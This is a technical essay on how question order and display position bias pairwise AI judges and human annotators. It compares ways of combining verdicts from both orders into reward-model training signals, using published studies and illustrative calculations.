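A QQ test would show whether a judge distinguishes between two responses equally often in both question orders. It would show much less about the reward, because the equality it tests doesn't depend on which response the judge prefers. A judge can satisfy the equality exactly and still pick a different winner in each order. It can also violate the equality badly and still give the same, correct reward gap in both orders.

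Nobody appears to have run a QQ test on pairs of AI responses. The calculations below use an old poll and invented numbers, so they illustrate what a test could show but are not findings about any judge.

### From one choice to two verdicts

A pairwise judge normally answers one question, "Which response is better?", but the QQ equality needs two. We could instead ask each judge "Is response A acceptable?" and "Is response B acceptable?", with half the judges asked about A first and the other half about B first. If the equality holds, the share of judges who accept exactly one response is the same in both orders.

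Split verdicts also connect this task to the reward. Suppose a judge accepts a response with probability σ(r − t), where r is the response's reward and t is the judge's threshold, and decides about each response separately. The odds of accepting A are then e^(r_A − t), and the odds of accepting B are e^(r_B − t). Dividing one by the other gives

P(only A accepted) / P(only B accepted) = e^(r_A − r_B).

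The threshold cancels, so strict and lenient judges produce the same ratio. Its logarithm is the Bradley–Terry reward gap.

Real judges may not behave this way, because comparing two responses can reveal differences that don't show up in separate verdicts. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four AI judges pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style, for example in how assertive they sounded. The judges gave identical scores to 85% to 93% of pairs when they scored each response alone, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared the responses directly. A reward gap estimated from acceptability verdicts may therefore differ from one estimated from pairwise labels, even with the same judge and the same responses.

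### Both responses before either question

The obvious procedure, in which annotators read A, judge A, read B and then judge B, has the same problem as the Rose–Jackson baseball poll, where people heard new background before each question. Annotators have read only the first item when they give their first verdict, and they read the other before giving their second. If split rates differ between the two orders, we can't tell whether the new reading or the first verdict caused the difference.

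Researchers should instead show both responses and then ask the two questions with nothing in between. One response must still appear first, so they need to vary display order and question order separately, which makes four groups. The equality applies within each display order, where everyone has read the same text before the first question. If the first question were always about the response displayed first, the two question-order groups would again have read different texts before answering it.

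Because both responses are already in view, any change in B's acceptance rate when its question moves from first to second comes from judging A, not from reading it. Some evidence suggests that judging has its own effect. In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) surveyed 868 managers and other professionals about their organizations. Each person twice thought about the organization's general state and then rated its strategy. On one of those occasions, they also rated the general state before rating the strategy. Giving that rating pushed the strategy rating further away from it.

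The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. White and colleagues sorted people by whether their strategy rating was lower or higher than their first rating, then compared that same strategy rating with the one given without the extra question. Random error alone would tend to make ratings selected for being low higher on another occasion, and those selected for being high lower. Their earlier laboratory experiments avoided this problem by using images already known to be positive or negative, and found the same effect.

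### Labels, saturation and population

In a QQ test, an AI judge has to answer both questions in one conversation, with its first verdict in view. If researchers ask the questions in separate conversations and multiply the acceptance rates, the split rate must be the same in both orders, so every judge passes.

A QQ test should leave out anything else that could influence the verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) had eight AI judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 counted as acceptable. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave a supposed earlier score, picked at random from those below 4. The note lowered the acceptance rate by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1, but had no clear effect for two of the Llama models. A score from an earlier stage of a pipeline could easily outweigh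 the effect of question order.

If the judge answers with letters, researchers need to swap what the letters stand for, since Kang found that doing so could reverse the result. They also need to swap the names of the responses, in case the judge prefers "response 1" to "response 2". If the judge answers "yes" or "no", they can ask half the time whether each response is unacceptable. They should report the results for each version before averaging them.

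They also need to check for saturation before calculating q. Leaving out the saturated pairs makes the test more informative, but the result then covers only responses on which the judge is unsure. Pairs that nearly everyone accepts cause a similar problem, because q cannot exceed .05 in size if at most 5% of verdicts are split in either order.

The result also depends on the mix of annotators in each question order. Suppose experts give split verdicts 30% of the time and other annotators 20% of the time, whatever the order. Both groups satisfy the equality. But if experts make up 70% of those asked about A first and 30% of those asked about B first, the split rates are 27% and 23%, and q is .04. Randomly assigning annotators to question orders prevents this. For an ensemble of AI judges, researchers have to fix the members and their weights in advance and use the same mixture in both orders.

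Annotators should also receive the same explanation of what their verdicts are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were shaping a learning system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm.

### How many judgments the test needs

If the split rate is p, the number of judgments needed in each question order is about

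n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / q².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true violation of size q. With the Clinton–Gore disagreement rate of .22 and a q of .02, n is about 6,700. Testing one pair of responses therefore takes about 13,400 judges for one display order and 26,800 for both. The largest national survey in the study by Wang and colleagues had 3,006 participants.

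Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, so the smaller test would cost at least $13,400 for a single pair, even if each annotator's two verdicts together cost only as much as one label. Larger violations cost much less to detect, because the number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of q. A q of .05 takes about 1,100 judgments per order.

Passing the test means showing that q lies within Kang's range of ±.02, which requires the whole interval for q to fit inside that range. Failing to detect a violation is not enough. If q is exactly zero, about 7,350 judgments per order give an 80% chance that the usual 90% interval will fit.

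Researchers who save money by pooling one judgment on each of thousands of different pairs need labels with a consistent meaning, for example that A is always the longer response. The sign of q depends on which response is labelled A, so with arbitrary labels the pooled q is expected to be zero however the judge behaves. Even with meaningful labels, opposite violations can cancel.

The alternative is to estimate q separately for each pair and check whether the estimates vary more than expected by chance. If 100 pairs each had a true q of .02 or −.02, detecting the extra variation with the same power would take about 350 judgments per pair in each order, or 70,000 in total. The individual estimates would still be imprecise, but publishing them would let others look for patterns that can't be seen in a pooled figure.

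An AI judge can give thousands of verdicts cheaply, but more calls do not make up for having few pairs. Kapetanovic and colleagues called each judge 24,000 times but treated the 20 texts as the units of analysis. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95% interval for the average change in score ran from −1.14 to −0.25. The interval was wide because the effect differed between texts, so more calls on the same texts would hardly have narrowed it.

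### What a pass leaves open

We can read the Clinton–Gore table as if it recorded verdicts on two responses, with Clinton as A and Gore as B. The share of split verdicts, where a person accepted only one response, is about 22% in both orders. When the question about A came first, 20 people accepted only A and 79 accepted only B, so the log-odds of A against B among the split verdicts are ln(20/79), or −1.37. When the question about B came first, the counts were 11 and 86, and the log-odds are −2.06. B's lead is therefore larger when the question about B comes first, even though q is almost zero.

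The difference between the two log-odds is 0.68, with a standard error of about 0.41 because only 31 people accepted A alone. Chance could explain a difference of that size. The poll shows that the equality allows such a shift, but it doesn't establish that one occurred.

The table sets the poll beside three invented judges.

| Case | Only A / only B accepted, A asked first | Only A / only B accepted, B asked first | q | Log-odds of A, A asked first | Log-odds of A, B asked first |
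|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton–Gore poll | 4.5% / 17.7% | 2.6% / 19.9% | −.003 | −1.37 | −2.06 |
| Projection, axes at 45 degrees | 35% / 15% | 2% / 48% | 0 | 0.85 | −3.18 |
| "Yes" repeated more often than "no" | 10% / 15% | 15% / 10% | 0 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| Fewer repeats when B is asked first | 6% / 16% | 9% / 24% | −.11 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The projection case uses the numbers Wang and Busemeyer chose to illustrate their model. Response A wins 70% of the split verdicts when its question comes first and 4% when it comes second, yet exactly half of all verdicts are split in each order. The winner can therefore change with question order even under the model that predicts the equality.

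In the next case, each response is acceptable half the time when asked about first. For the second response, the judge repeats an earlier "yes" 60% of the time and an earlier "no" 40% of the time, and otherwise answers as if asked about that response first. Whichever response comes second then wins 60% of the split verdicts. The QQ equality still holds because the two acceptance rates are equal, so the test doesn't detect this bias. A small bias is also most likely to decide the winner when responses are this closely matched.

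The QQ equality requires a judge to discriminate between two responses equally often in both orders, but it doesn't constrain which response wins or by how much. To study the reward, a researcher can use the same verdicts to compare the log-odds in the two orders directly. Detecting a shift as large as the one in the Clinton–Gore table would take about 1,250 judgments per order, far fewer than testing for a q of .02 would.

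### What a failure could reveal

The last judge in the table fails the test but gives a consistent reward gap. It calls A acceptable 60% of the time and B 80% when each is asked about first. It repeats its first answer half the time when A comes first and a quarter of the time when B does, so the split rate is 22% with A first and 33% with B first. Within each order, repetition removes the same proportion of both kinds of split verdict, so B leads by 0.98 in both orders, as it would without repetition. A developer would lose some informative labels, but the repetition would not bias the reward.

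Suppose the acceptance rates stay at 60% and 80%, but the judge repeats a "yes" 60% of the time and a "no" 40% of the time in both orders. Then q is only .04, but B's lead is 1.39 when A comes first and 0.58 when B comes first, instead of 0.98. The violation is smaller than in the previous example but the error in the reward is larger, so the size of q is a poor guide to the size of that error.

To tell these habits apart, researchers need to measure how often the second verdict matches the first after a "yes" and after a "no", separately for each question order. Kang also suggests checking which of the two formulas for unequal repetition fits q across many pairs of questions. The comparison works only if the same repetition rates apply to all pairs, an assumption researchers would have to justify before looking at the results.

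A failure could also mean that something other than the first verdict changed between the questions. An annotator might scroll back and reread one response. An AI judge that explains its reasoning before each verdict adds text that depends on which question came first, much as the baseball interviewers did with their background stories. Asking for only the verdicts removes this text, but the result may not apply to judges that normally reason in writing. Running the test with and without explanations would show whether they affect the result.

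A violation counts against the projection model, but it doesn't identify the cause or rule out other quantum models. Passing doesn't show that a judge is quantum-like, unbiased or accurate. For example, a judge that accepts every response passes because it never gives a split verdict.

### Errors around a preference, or a preference formed by asking?

Order effects can be read as errors around a true preference, where an annotator already prefers one response and the order of the questions pushes the recorded verdict away from that preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say reward models usually assume that each pair has a fixed probability that one response is preferred, and that disagreement is noise around it. They then let the reward depend on the annotator's state, so that training fits an average over states. Question order could play the same role, but its effects would average out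 only if they were centred on the true preference.

Alternatively, asking the question may help form the preference, which Wang and Busemeyer believe happens with unfamiliar pairs of questions. Inside Science reports Wang's broader view that people piece together opinions on complex issues according to the situation. This may also be true of annotators, who usually see a pair of responses for the first time when they judge it. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* goes further, stating that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away".

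The QQ equality can't distinguish between these views, because the settled-opinion model and the projection model both satisfy it and both fit the Clinton–Gore poll. Under the settled-opinion model, 28% of respondents trust only Gore and 5% trust only Clinton before anyone asks. If these were verdicts on two responses, the true reward gap would be ln(28/5), or 1.72, in both orders, and the observed gaps of 1.37 and 2.06 would differ from it because of sampling error. Under the projection model, there may be no single gap to recover, because each order has its own.

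Ghose (2025), in *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing*, warns against treating any order effect as evidence that preferences are constructed. When there is an order effect, no single table of joint answers can reproduce both question orders, but the change in answer rates may only show that people respond differently under different conditions. In the settled-opinion model, for example, opinions stay the same while some of the reported answers change.

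Which view is more plausible probably depends on what the judge is asked. Whether a calculation is correct does not depend on question order, so an order effect there is an error. Judgments of tone are less clear-cut. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" as 87 one time and 54 another. The annotator could reasonably have seen the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second, and there may be no underlying preference that one of these scores misreports.

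Defenders of the error view can reply that a richer Bradley–Terry model, with extra terms for annotators and items, could fit such patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but say we would still need to tell different kinds of answer apart. Their objection also holds for question order. A model with an order term can predict that B will lead by 1.37 in one order and 2.06 in the other, but good predictions don't establish that either figure, or one between them, measures what the annotator really wants.

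Researchers could repeat a question, as Busemeyer and Wang did, by asking judges about A, then B, then A again, while a control group did an unrelated task of the same length instead of judging B. If verdicts on A changed more often in the group that judged B, then judging B would have caused some of the changes. But the result wouldn't show whether judging B altered the preference or distorted the report of a stable one.

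Researchers could also let both groups revise their verdicts, with plenty of time and both responses in view. If question order had obscured a true preference, the groups' verdicts should move closer together. If they stayed apart, defenders of the error view would have to explain why reflection did not remove the error. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because people might form the same preference only while reflecting.

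## How should judgments that change with order be combined into a reward?

Developers should usually show a judge each pair of responses in both orders and average the two log-odds. If position shifts the log-odds by equal and opposite amounts in the two orders, this average equals the true reward gap. Averaging the two win rates underestimates that gap, and keeping only the pairs on which both verdicts agree doubles it. The clearest evidence from finished models comes from image generation and also favours combining log-odds.

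### One pair, six rules

Suppose response A truly leads response B by 1 in log-odds, and appearing first adds b = 2 to a response's log-odds. Without position bias, A would win 73.1% of the time. With it, A's log-odds are 1 + 2 = 3 when A appears first, so it wins 95.3% of the time, and 1 − 2 = −1 when A appears second, so it wins 26.9% of the time.

| Rule | Calculation | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
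| Always show A first | ln(.953 / .047) | 3.00 |
| Always show A second | ln(.269 / .731) | −1.00 |
| Average the winning rates | ln(.611 / .389) | 0.45 |
| Average the log-odds | (3 − 1) / 2 | 1.00 |
| Keep only matching verdicts | ln(.256 / .035) | 2.00 |
| Count conflicting verdicts as ties | ln(.611 / .389) | 0.45 |

Averaging the winning rates gives 61.1%, well below 73.1% and equivalent to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.45. Coming first raises A's winning rate by only 22 points, because it is already fairly high, while coming second lowers it by 46. A developer who collects one verdict per pair in random order gets the same gap, since a Bradley–Terry model with no order term is fitted only to the overall winning rate. Shuffling therefore prevents either position from being favoured overall, but the gap still shrinks.

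*DIAL* proves that this shrinkage never changes which response is ahead. But small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. With b = 2, very small gaps shrink to 42% of their true size, while a gap of 6 becomes 4.68, or 78%. The shrunken gaps also don't add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, but averaging the winning rates gives gaps of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05. No set of rewards can match all three, because the first two imply a gap of 0.90 between A and C.

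That mismatch is small, but a more serious problem arises if b differs between kinds of task. Very small gaps in quality keep 94% of their size when b is 0.5, so if a judge has b = 0.5 on code and b = 2 on poems, the same small gap produces more than twice as much reward on code.

Averaging the log-odds avoids this because b is added in one order and subtracted in the other, so it cancels in every pair.

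The rule that keeps only matching verdicts also removes b. If the two verdicts are independent, A wins both with probability .953 × .269 = .256, and B wins both with probability .047 × .731 = .035. In general, if g is the true gap, the odds of A winning both are

e^(g + b) × e^(g − b) = e^(2g),

so the fitted gap is 2g whatever the value of b. This doubling is easy to correct, because it is the same for every pair. A developer can halve the rewards, or double the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version. The larger cost is lost data. In the example, 71% of pairs produce conflicting verdicts and drop out, and close pairs drop out more often than lopsided ones.

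Counting a conflict as half a win for each response keeps those pairs, but it is the same as averaging the winning rates. If p₁ and p₂ are A's winning rates in the two orders, A's expected score is

p₁p₂ + ½[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] = ½(p₁ + p₂).

### When the judge never varies

These calculations assume that the judge's verdicts vary when it repeats a comparison. A deterministic judge always picks the response with positive log-odds. In the example, it picks whichever response comes first, so A wins 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other. The tie rule gives a gap of zero, and the matching rule discards the pair. Log-odds estimated from the verdicts can't be averaged, because they are plus infinity in one order and minus infinity in the other.

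The same happens whenever the gap is smaller than b. A pair with a gap of 0.1 and a pair with a gap of 1.9 produce identical verdicts, so the verdicts on close pairs don't show which response is better. When the gap is larger than b, the better response wins in both orders, and a gap of 2.1 produces the same verdicts as a gap of 10.

Comparisons with other responses can recover some of the lost information. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1.5. A beats C in both orders because their gap is 2.5, but B ties with C. A therefore ranks above B, even though the two tie when compared directly.

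A simpler method is to read the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers. A judge that picks the first response in both orders may still put the log-odds of the first response at 3 when it is A and at 1 when it is B, which reveals a preference for A. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, apply this method to models that judge images. For one judge, conflicting verdicts produced ties on 45% of pairs drawn from the three images that people had ranked highest. Adding the log-odds for the same image from both orders put most such pairs in order. The method requires access to the probabilities of the judge's first answer token. Chang and colleagues leave to future work judges that reason at length or that developers can reach only through a company's interface.

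### Estimating the order effect

A developer can also estimate the order effect b and subtract it. Davidson and Beaver added such a term to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. The developer estimates the rewards and b together, choosing the values that best fit all the verdicts. In a reward model that scores text, the developer would add b to the reward difference during training and leave it out when scoring new responses.

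This approach doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and A before C. Adding the log-odds of A over B to those of B over C, then subtracting those of A over C, cancels all three rewards and leaves only the order terms, b + b − b = b. More generally, *DIAL* proves that if the comparisons connect all the items, b can be estimated whenever some loop of comparisons has order terms that don't cancel.

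If a company compares each new chatbot only with old ones and always shows the new one first, it can't tell whether the new chatbots are better or the judge favours the first position, however many labels it collects. The HelpSteer2 labels, in which the second response won slightly more often, would have a milder form of this problem if stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

The order term also assumes that a judge has the same b on every pair, which the evidence on AI judges contradicts. Averaging the log-odds from both orders assumes less, because b can differ from pair to pair as long as the two responses in each pair gain equally from coming first.

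A single pair can't show whether both responses gain equally from coming first. If the log-odds favoring A are 3 when A comes first and −1 when B does, they fit a true gap of 1 with each response gaining 2 from first place (b = 2). They fit a true gap of 0 equally well if A gains 3 and B gains 1, and averaging would then wrongly put A ahead by 1. The gains might differ because, for example, an opening summary helps a response more in first place than in second.

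An estimate of b may also become outdated during training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that as a language model trains, its text becomes less like the text its reward model learned from. Yin and colleagues found that judges favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. If that pattern holds for responses, the order bias could reverse as the language model improves, and the original correction would then make the bias worse.

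### Adding human labels

Removing b recovers the AI judge's own preferences, which may differ from people's. *DIAL* therefore adds a second stage that uses a limited number of human comparisons. *DIAL* first fits an order term and a set of rewards for each judge, then extracts the pattern the judges share. The simplest version uses the human labels only to estimate how strongly people's preferences follow that pattern. This requires very few labels, but it assumes that people rank the items as the judges do. A richer version also uses the main ways the judges disagree.

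*DIAL* calculates when this shortcut is worthwhile. With 20 chatbots and n human comparisons, the simplest version predicts people's choices better than fitting 20 separate human rewards if the mismatch between people and judges adds less than about 9/n to the average loss. That limit is .09 with 100 comparisons and .003 with 3,200, so with enough comparisons, even a small mismatch makes the separate rewards predict better. An adaptive version uses the human labels to adjust the shared pattern and chooses how much to rely on the AI labels by estimating how well each setting would predict a human label left out of the fit.

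The experiments used more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks. When only 5% of comparisons appeared in the reverse order, a model without order terms became much worse at predicting human choices. *DIAL* stayed stable, both in that test and after the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. On data from Chatbot Arena, *DIAL* ranked the chatbots well with fewer than 800 comparisons. A model based on human labels alone needed 800 to produce finite rewards in every test, because a chatbot that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting reward.

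These experiments gave each chatbot a single reward across all prompts, so they don't show that the same method would work for a reward model that scores each response to each prompt.

### Judges trained with both orders

Position bias can dominate a reward model's judgments. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several pairwise reward models with the responses in one fixed order, then with every pair reversed. One of them, RRM-7B, scored 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a judge can tell which response followed explicit instructions.

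| Reward model | PPE-IFEval, two orders | IFBench, two orders | Average difference, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% / 75.8% | 30.2% / 74.2% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% / 50.4% | 53.8% / 54.1% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% / 67.2% | 66.4% / 64.4% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% / 71.0% | 65.3% / 66.9% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B's average accuracy over the two orders is about 53% on PPE-IFEval, barely better than guessing. The large difference in accuracy between orders also depends on how the benchmark arranges its answers. If the correct response came first in exactly half the pairs, a judge that always picked the first response would score 50% in both orders, which would hide its bias. Similar accuracy in both orders is therefore weak evidence that a judge gives the same verdicts in both.

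Xu, Liu and colleagues propose Rubric-ARM, which trains one model to write scoring criteria for a prompt and another to judge responses against them. They credit its stability partly to shuffling the response order while training the judge. But results from Rubric-RM, an earlier system that learned to write and apply criteria from examples, already differed by only 2.5 points between orders, so most of the stability may come from the explicit criteria or the starting model.

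Shuffling also doesn't guarantee a stable judge at every point in training. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a small evaluator on 50,000 human preference labels, swapping the replies at random. The evaluator reads a language model's internal activations for two replies and gives a positive score if it favours the first. Kirin splits that score into two parts:

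content part = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]
order part = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)],

where s(A, B) is the score when A comes first. In the constant-shift model, the content part is g and the order part is b.

After two rounds of training, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. The evaluator agreed with the human label on 94.9% of pairs when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. Judging each pair once in a random order would have given 57.1% agreement, while combining the scores from both orders gave 64.7%. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% because its test always put the preferred reply first.

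Developers can also reward consistency directly. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges on 22,000 pairs of responses, constructed so that the better response was known. In some pairs, the worse response answered an altered version of the prompt, and in others it gave a wrong answer to a maths problem. The judge saw each pair in both orders and received the consistency reward only if it chose the better response both times.

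Rewarding a judge only when it is right in both orders penalizes position bias much more than rewarding each verdict separately does. A judge that always picks the first response is right half the time, like a coin toss, but it is never right in both orders, whereas a coin toss is right in both a quarter of the time. In the worked example, removing the shift would raise the average chance of choosing A from 61% to 73%, and the chance of choosing A in both orders from 26% to 53%.

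On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 48.6% to 60.0% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 32.3% to 42.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. An earlier method that used the same training pairs reached 56.6% with the larger model, so much of that model's gain comes from the training data.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge from ordinary preference labels, rewarding it when the better response got the higher score. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a pairwise reward model initially favoured the second response but moved towards choosing each position equally often during reinforcement learning. An extra weighting step made this balance steadier from batch to batch. A model can choose each position equally often overall and still have opposite biases on different pairs, so both-order accuracy is a better target.

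### Does the final model improve?

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily produce a better language model, so the combination rules also need to be tested by training models with them. Chang and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. It produced eight images for each prompt, and an AI judge compared all 28 pairs. Each image's reward was its number of wins plus half its number of ties. They kept the judge and the training method fixed while changing how the judge's answers became rewards.

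They measured the results with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict human preferences between images. The last two columns show how often it scored the trained generator's image higher than the original generator's.

| Rule | Judge calls per group | Share of possible gain when choosing the best of eight | Win rate after 200 steps | Win rate after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 47.7% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
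| Both orders, conflicts as ties | 56 | 56.1% | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Both orders, log-odds added | 56 | 64.2% | 66.4% | 74.3% |

The one-order rule rewarded images for being generated early. The software always showed the earlier image first, and the judge preferred the image shown first in 62.5% of comparisons. Average reward therefore fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although an image's place in the group had nothing to do with its quality.

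Adding the log-odds beat the one-order rule by 3.4 points across 24 pairs of training runs, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 6.4. One-order training still did worse when given the same computing time. The advantage over counting conflicts as ties is less certain. It was 3.2 points after 200 steps, with a standard error of about 1.8 if the runs are independent, based on 16 runs per rule that varied by about 5 points. In a separate test, human raters preferred images from the generator trained with log-odds 53.1% of the time, with an interval that includes 50%. Adding log-odds had a clear advantage when the judge only had to pick the best of eight images.

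We would expect this gain from log-odds if many pairs are close and the judge is nearly deterministic. Combining verdicts from both orders and adding log-odds from both orders each remove the advantage of the first position, but only adding log-odds can separate pairs that are tied on verdicts. Language models might benefit similarly, but we would have to test them separately.

Rubric-ARM provides weaker evidence on text. For direct preference optimization, it keeps only pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. For online reinforcement learning, it averages the two verdicts, so each response gets a reward of 0, ½ or 1 against a reference response. Online training with these rewards raised the average benchmark score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when the rewards came from RM-R1. Rubric-ARM is also a more accurate judge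 than RM-R1, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling order better.

### Trusting some labels less

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, take a different approach, which gives less weight to labels that look biased. They write the probability of a label as σ(β(r_c − r_r)), where r_c and r_r are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses and β is the assumed rationality of the choice. An AI judge estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias such as anchoring. The label then gets

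β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

Lowering every label's β by the same factor wouldn't help, because it only rescales the rewards. Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the unbiased answer. When the two rewards are equal, each label shifts the gap between them in proportion to its β. So the unbiased answer gets the higher reward only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label.

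Horter and colleagues tested this with simulated labels, three-quarters of which favoured the biased answer to a multiple-choice question. They fitted a reward model to the labels and used it to train a Mistral language model. On 2,900 new questions, the trained model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% with a fixed β and 42.4% before any training. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, the method still reached 53.5%.

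The result depends heavily on how well the judge detects bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for all 21 types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point for the four types on which the judge was close to guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong. The experiment shows that a language model can learn from an accurate bias detector despite bad labels, but not that such a detector exists for ordinary human feedback.

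The term b is better suited than β to handling display order. Position bias pushes labels in a known direction, while lowering β treats them as more random. If every annotator sees A first and leans towards it, reducing all their β values equally still leaves A ahead.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be paternalistic, because an AI system decides that a person's stated choice isn't the one they really want. They respond that they apply it only to biases psychologists have long studied. With display order, developers could rely more on the annotators by showing each person the same pair in both orders and lowering β when their choices conflict. This would double the number of judgments, and an annotator who remembered the first choice might repeat it.

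### Consistent and wrong

A consistent judge can still be consistently wrong. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* cautions that a judge's other biases remain after its position bias is gone. For example, averaging a judge's log-odds over the two orders doesn't change its preference for long responses, and keeping only matching verdicts doubles that preference along with everything else in the fitted gap.

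Kirin's evaluator, for example, became consistent during training but hardly got better at telling which reply people preferred. In the second round, when its order part was at its largest, it agreed with the human label on 64.7% of pairs once Kirin combined the scores from both orders. By the fourth round, its order part had almost disappeared, but agreement was still only 65.3%.

Consistency mainly saves money here. Once the bias was gone, judging each pair in one order was enough to reach about 65%, while the earlier version needed both orders. If a developer can afford both, the better judge is the one whose combined verdict is right more often, even if its individual verdicts change with the order more often.

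This objection is strongest against methods that reward agreement alone, since a judge can satisfy them by following any fixed habit. The reward used by Whitehouse and colleagues is safer because a judge that gives the same wrong answer twice earns nothing. But it still depends on correct labels. Developers can check the final answer in mathematics, but they need human judgments for tone or creativity, and those may have order effects too.

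### Beyond a single number

Judgments sometimes change in ways that no fixed shift explains. Annotators may have different goals, or the same person may value brevity in one context and detail in another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Display order is hidden context when the developer doesn't record it.

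They prove that if labels cover all pairs evenly, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The Borda count reflects how often people prefer a response but not how much it matters to them. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and prefer other material to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training with the reward model therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms a minority.

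Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards for each response. They tested it on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. It identified responses where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing responses with a wide range of rewards also made the model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

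A range has to be reduced to a single number before it can guide training. A developer could use the average or a more cautious estimate, and that choice can change which response wins. The width of the range also doesn't show what caused the variation. In the worked example, a model without access to the display order could represent A's lead as 3 half the time and −1 the other half, even though the order explains the whole difference. Distributional rewards are therefore more useful for contexts that developers can't record or control.

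Another approach is to predict the winner of each pair directly, without giving either response its own reward. Kirin tested one such model, which computes ½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)], where g is a neural network that reads both responses. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result, so position bias is impossible. The model can also represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

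The added flexibility helped little. The pairwise network chose the preferred reply 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a similar network that scored each reply separately (95% interval for the difference, 0.0 to 1.4 points). Two further comparisons gave differences of −0.3 and 0.0 points. On those labels, giving each reply a single score lowered accuracy by at most a point or so, though a different network or more varied annotators might give another result.

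Pairwise models also require more computation. A conventional reward model scores eight responses with eight calculations, while comparing them all in both orders takes 56 judge calls. In the image experiment, each training step took 81 seconds with these pairwise comparisons and 44 seconds with a single judge call that showed all eight images together.

When judgments form a cycle, the winner can also depend on which other candidates are present. In an example from Chang and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and their tie-break by margin selects A. They then add D, which beats A but loses to B and C. Counting wins now selects B, although no verdict among the original three has changed. To prevent this, they first remove any candidate that loses to a rival which also beats everything the candidate beats. C beats both D and A, so D is removed and A remains the winner. They use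 this step to pick a single image, but not to calculate training rewards.

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, training rewards that count wins are the same for all three responses, as are the rewards from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to balanced labels. The pairwise method has an advantage when the labels omit the comparison between A and C, because a judge that compares every pair can detect that C beats A.
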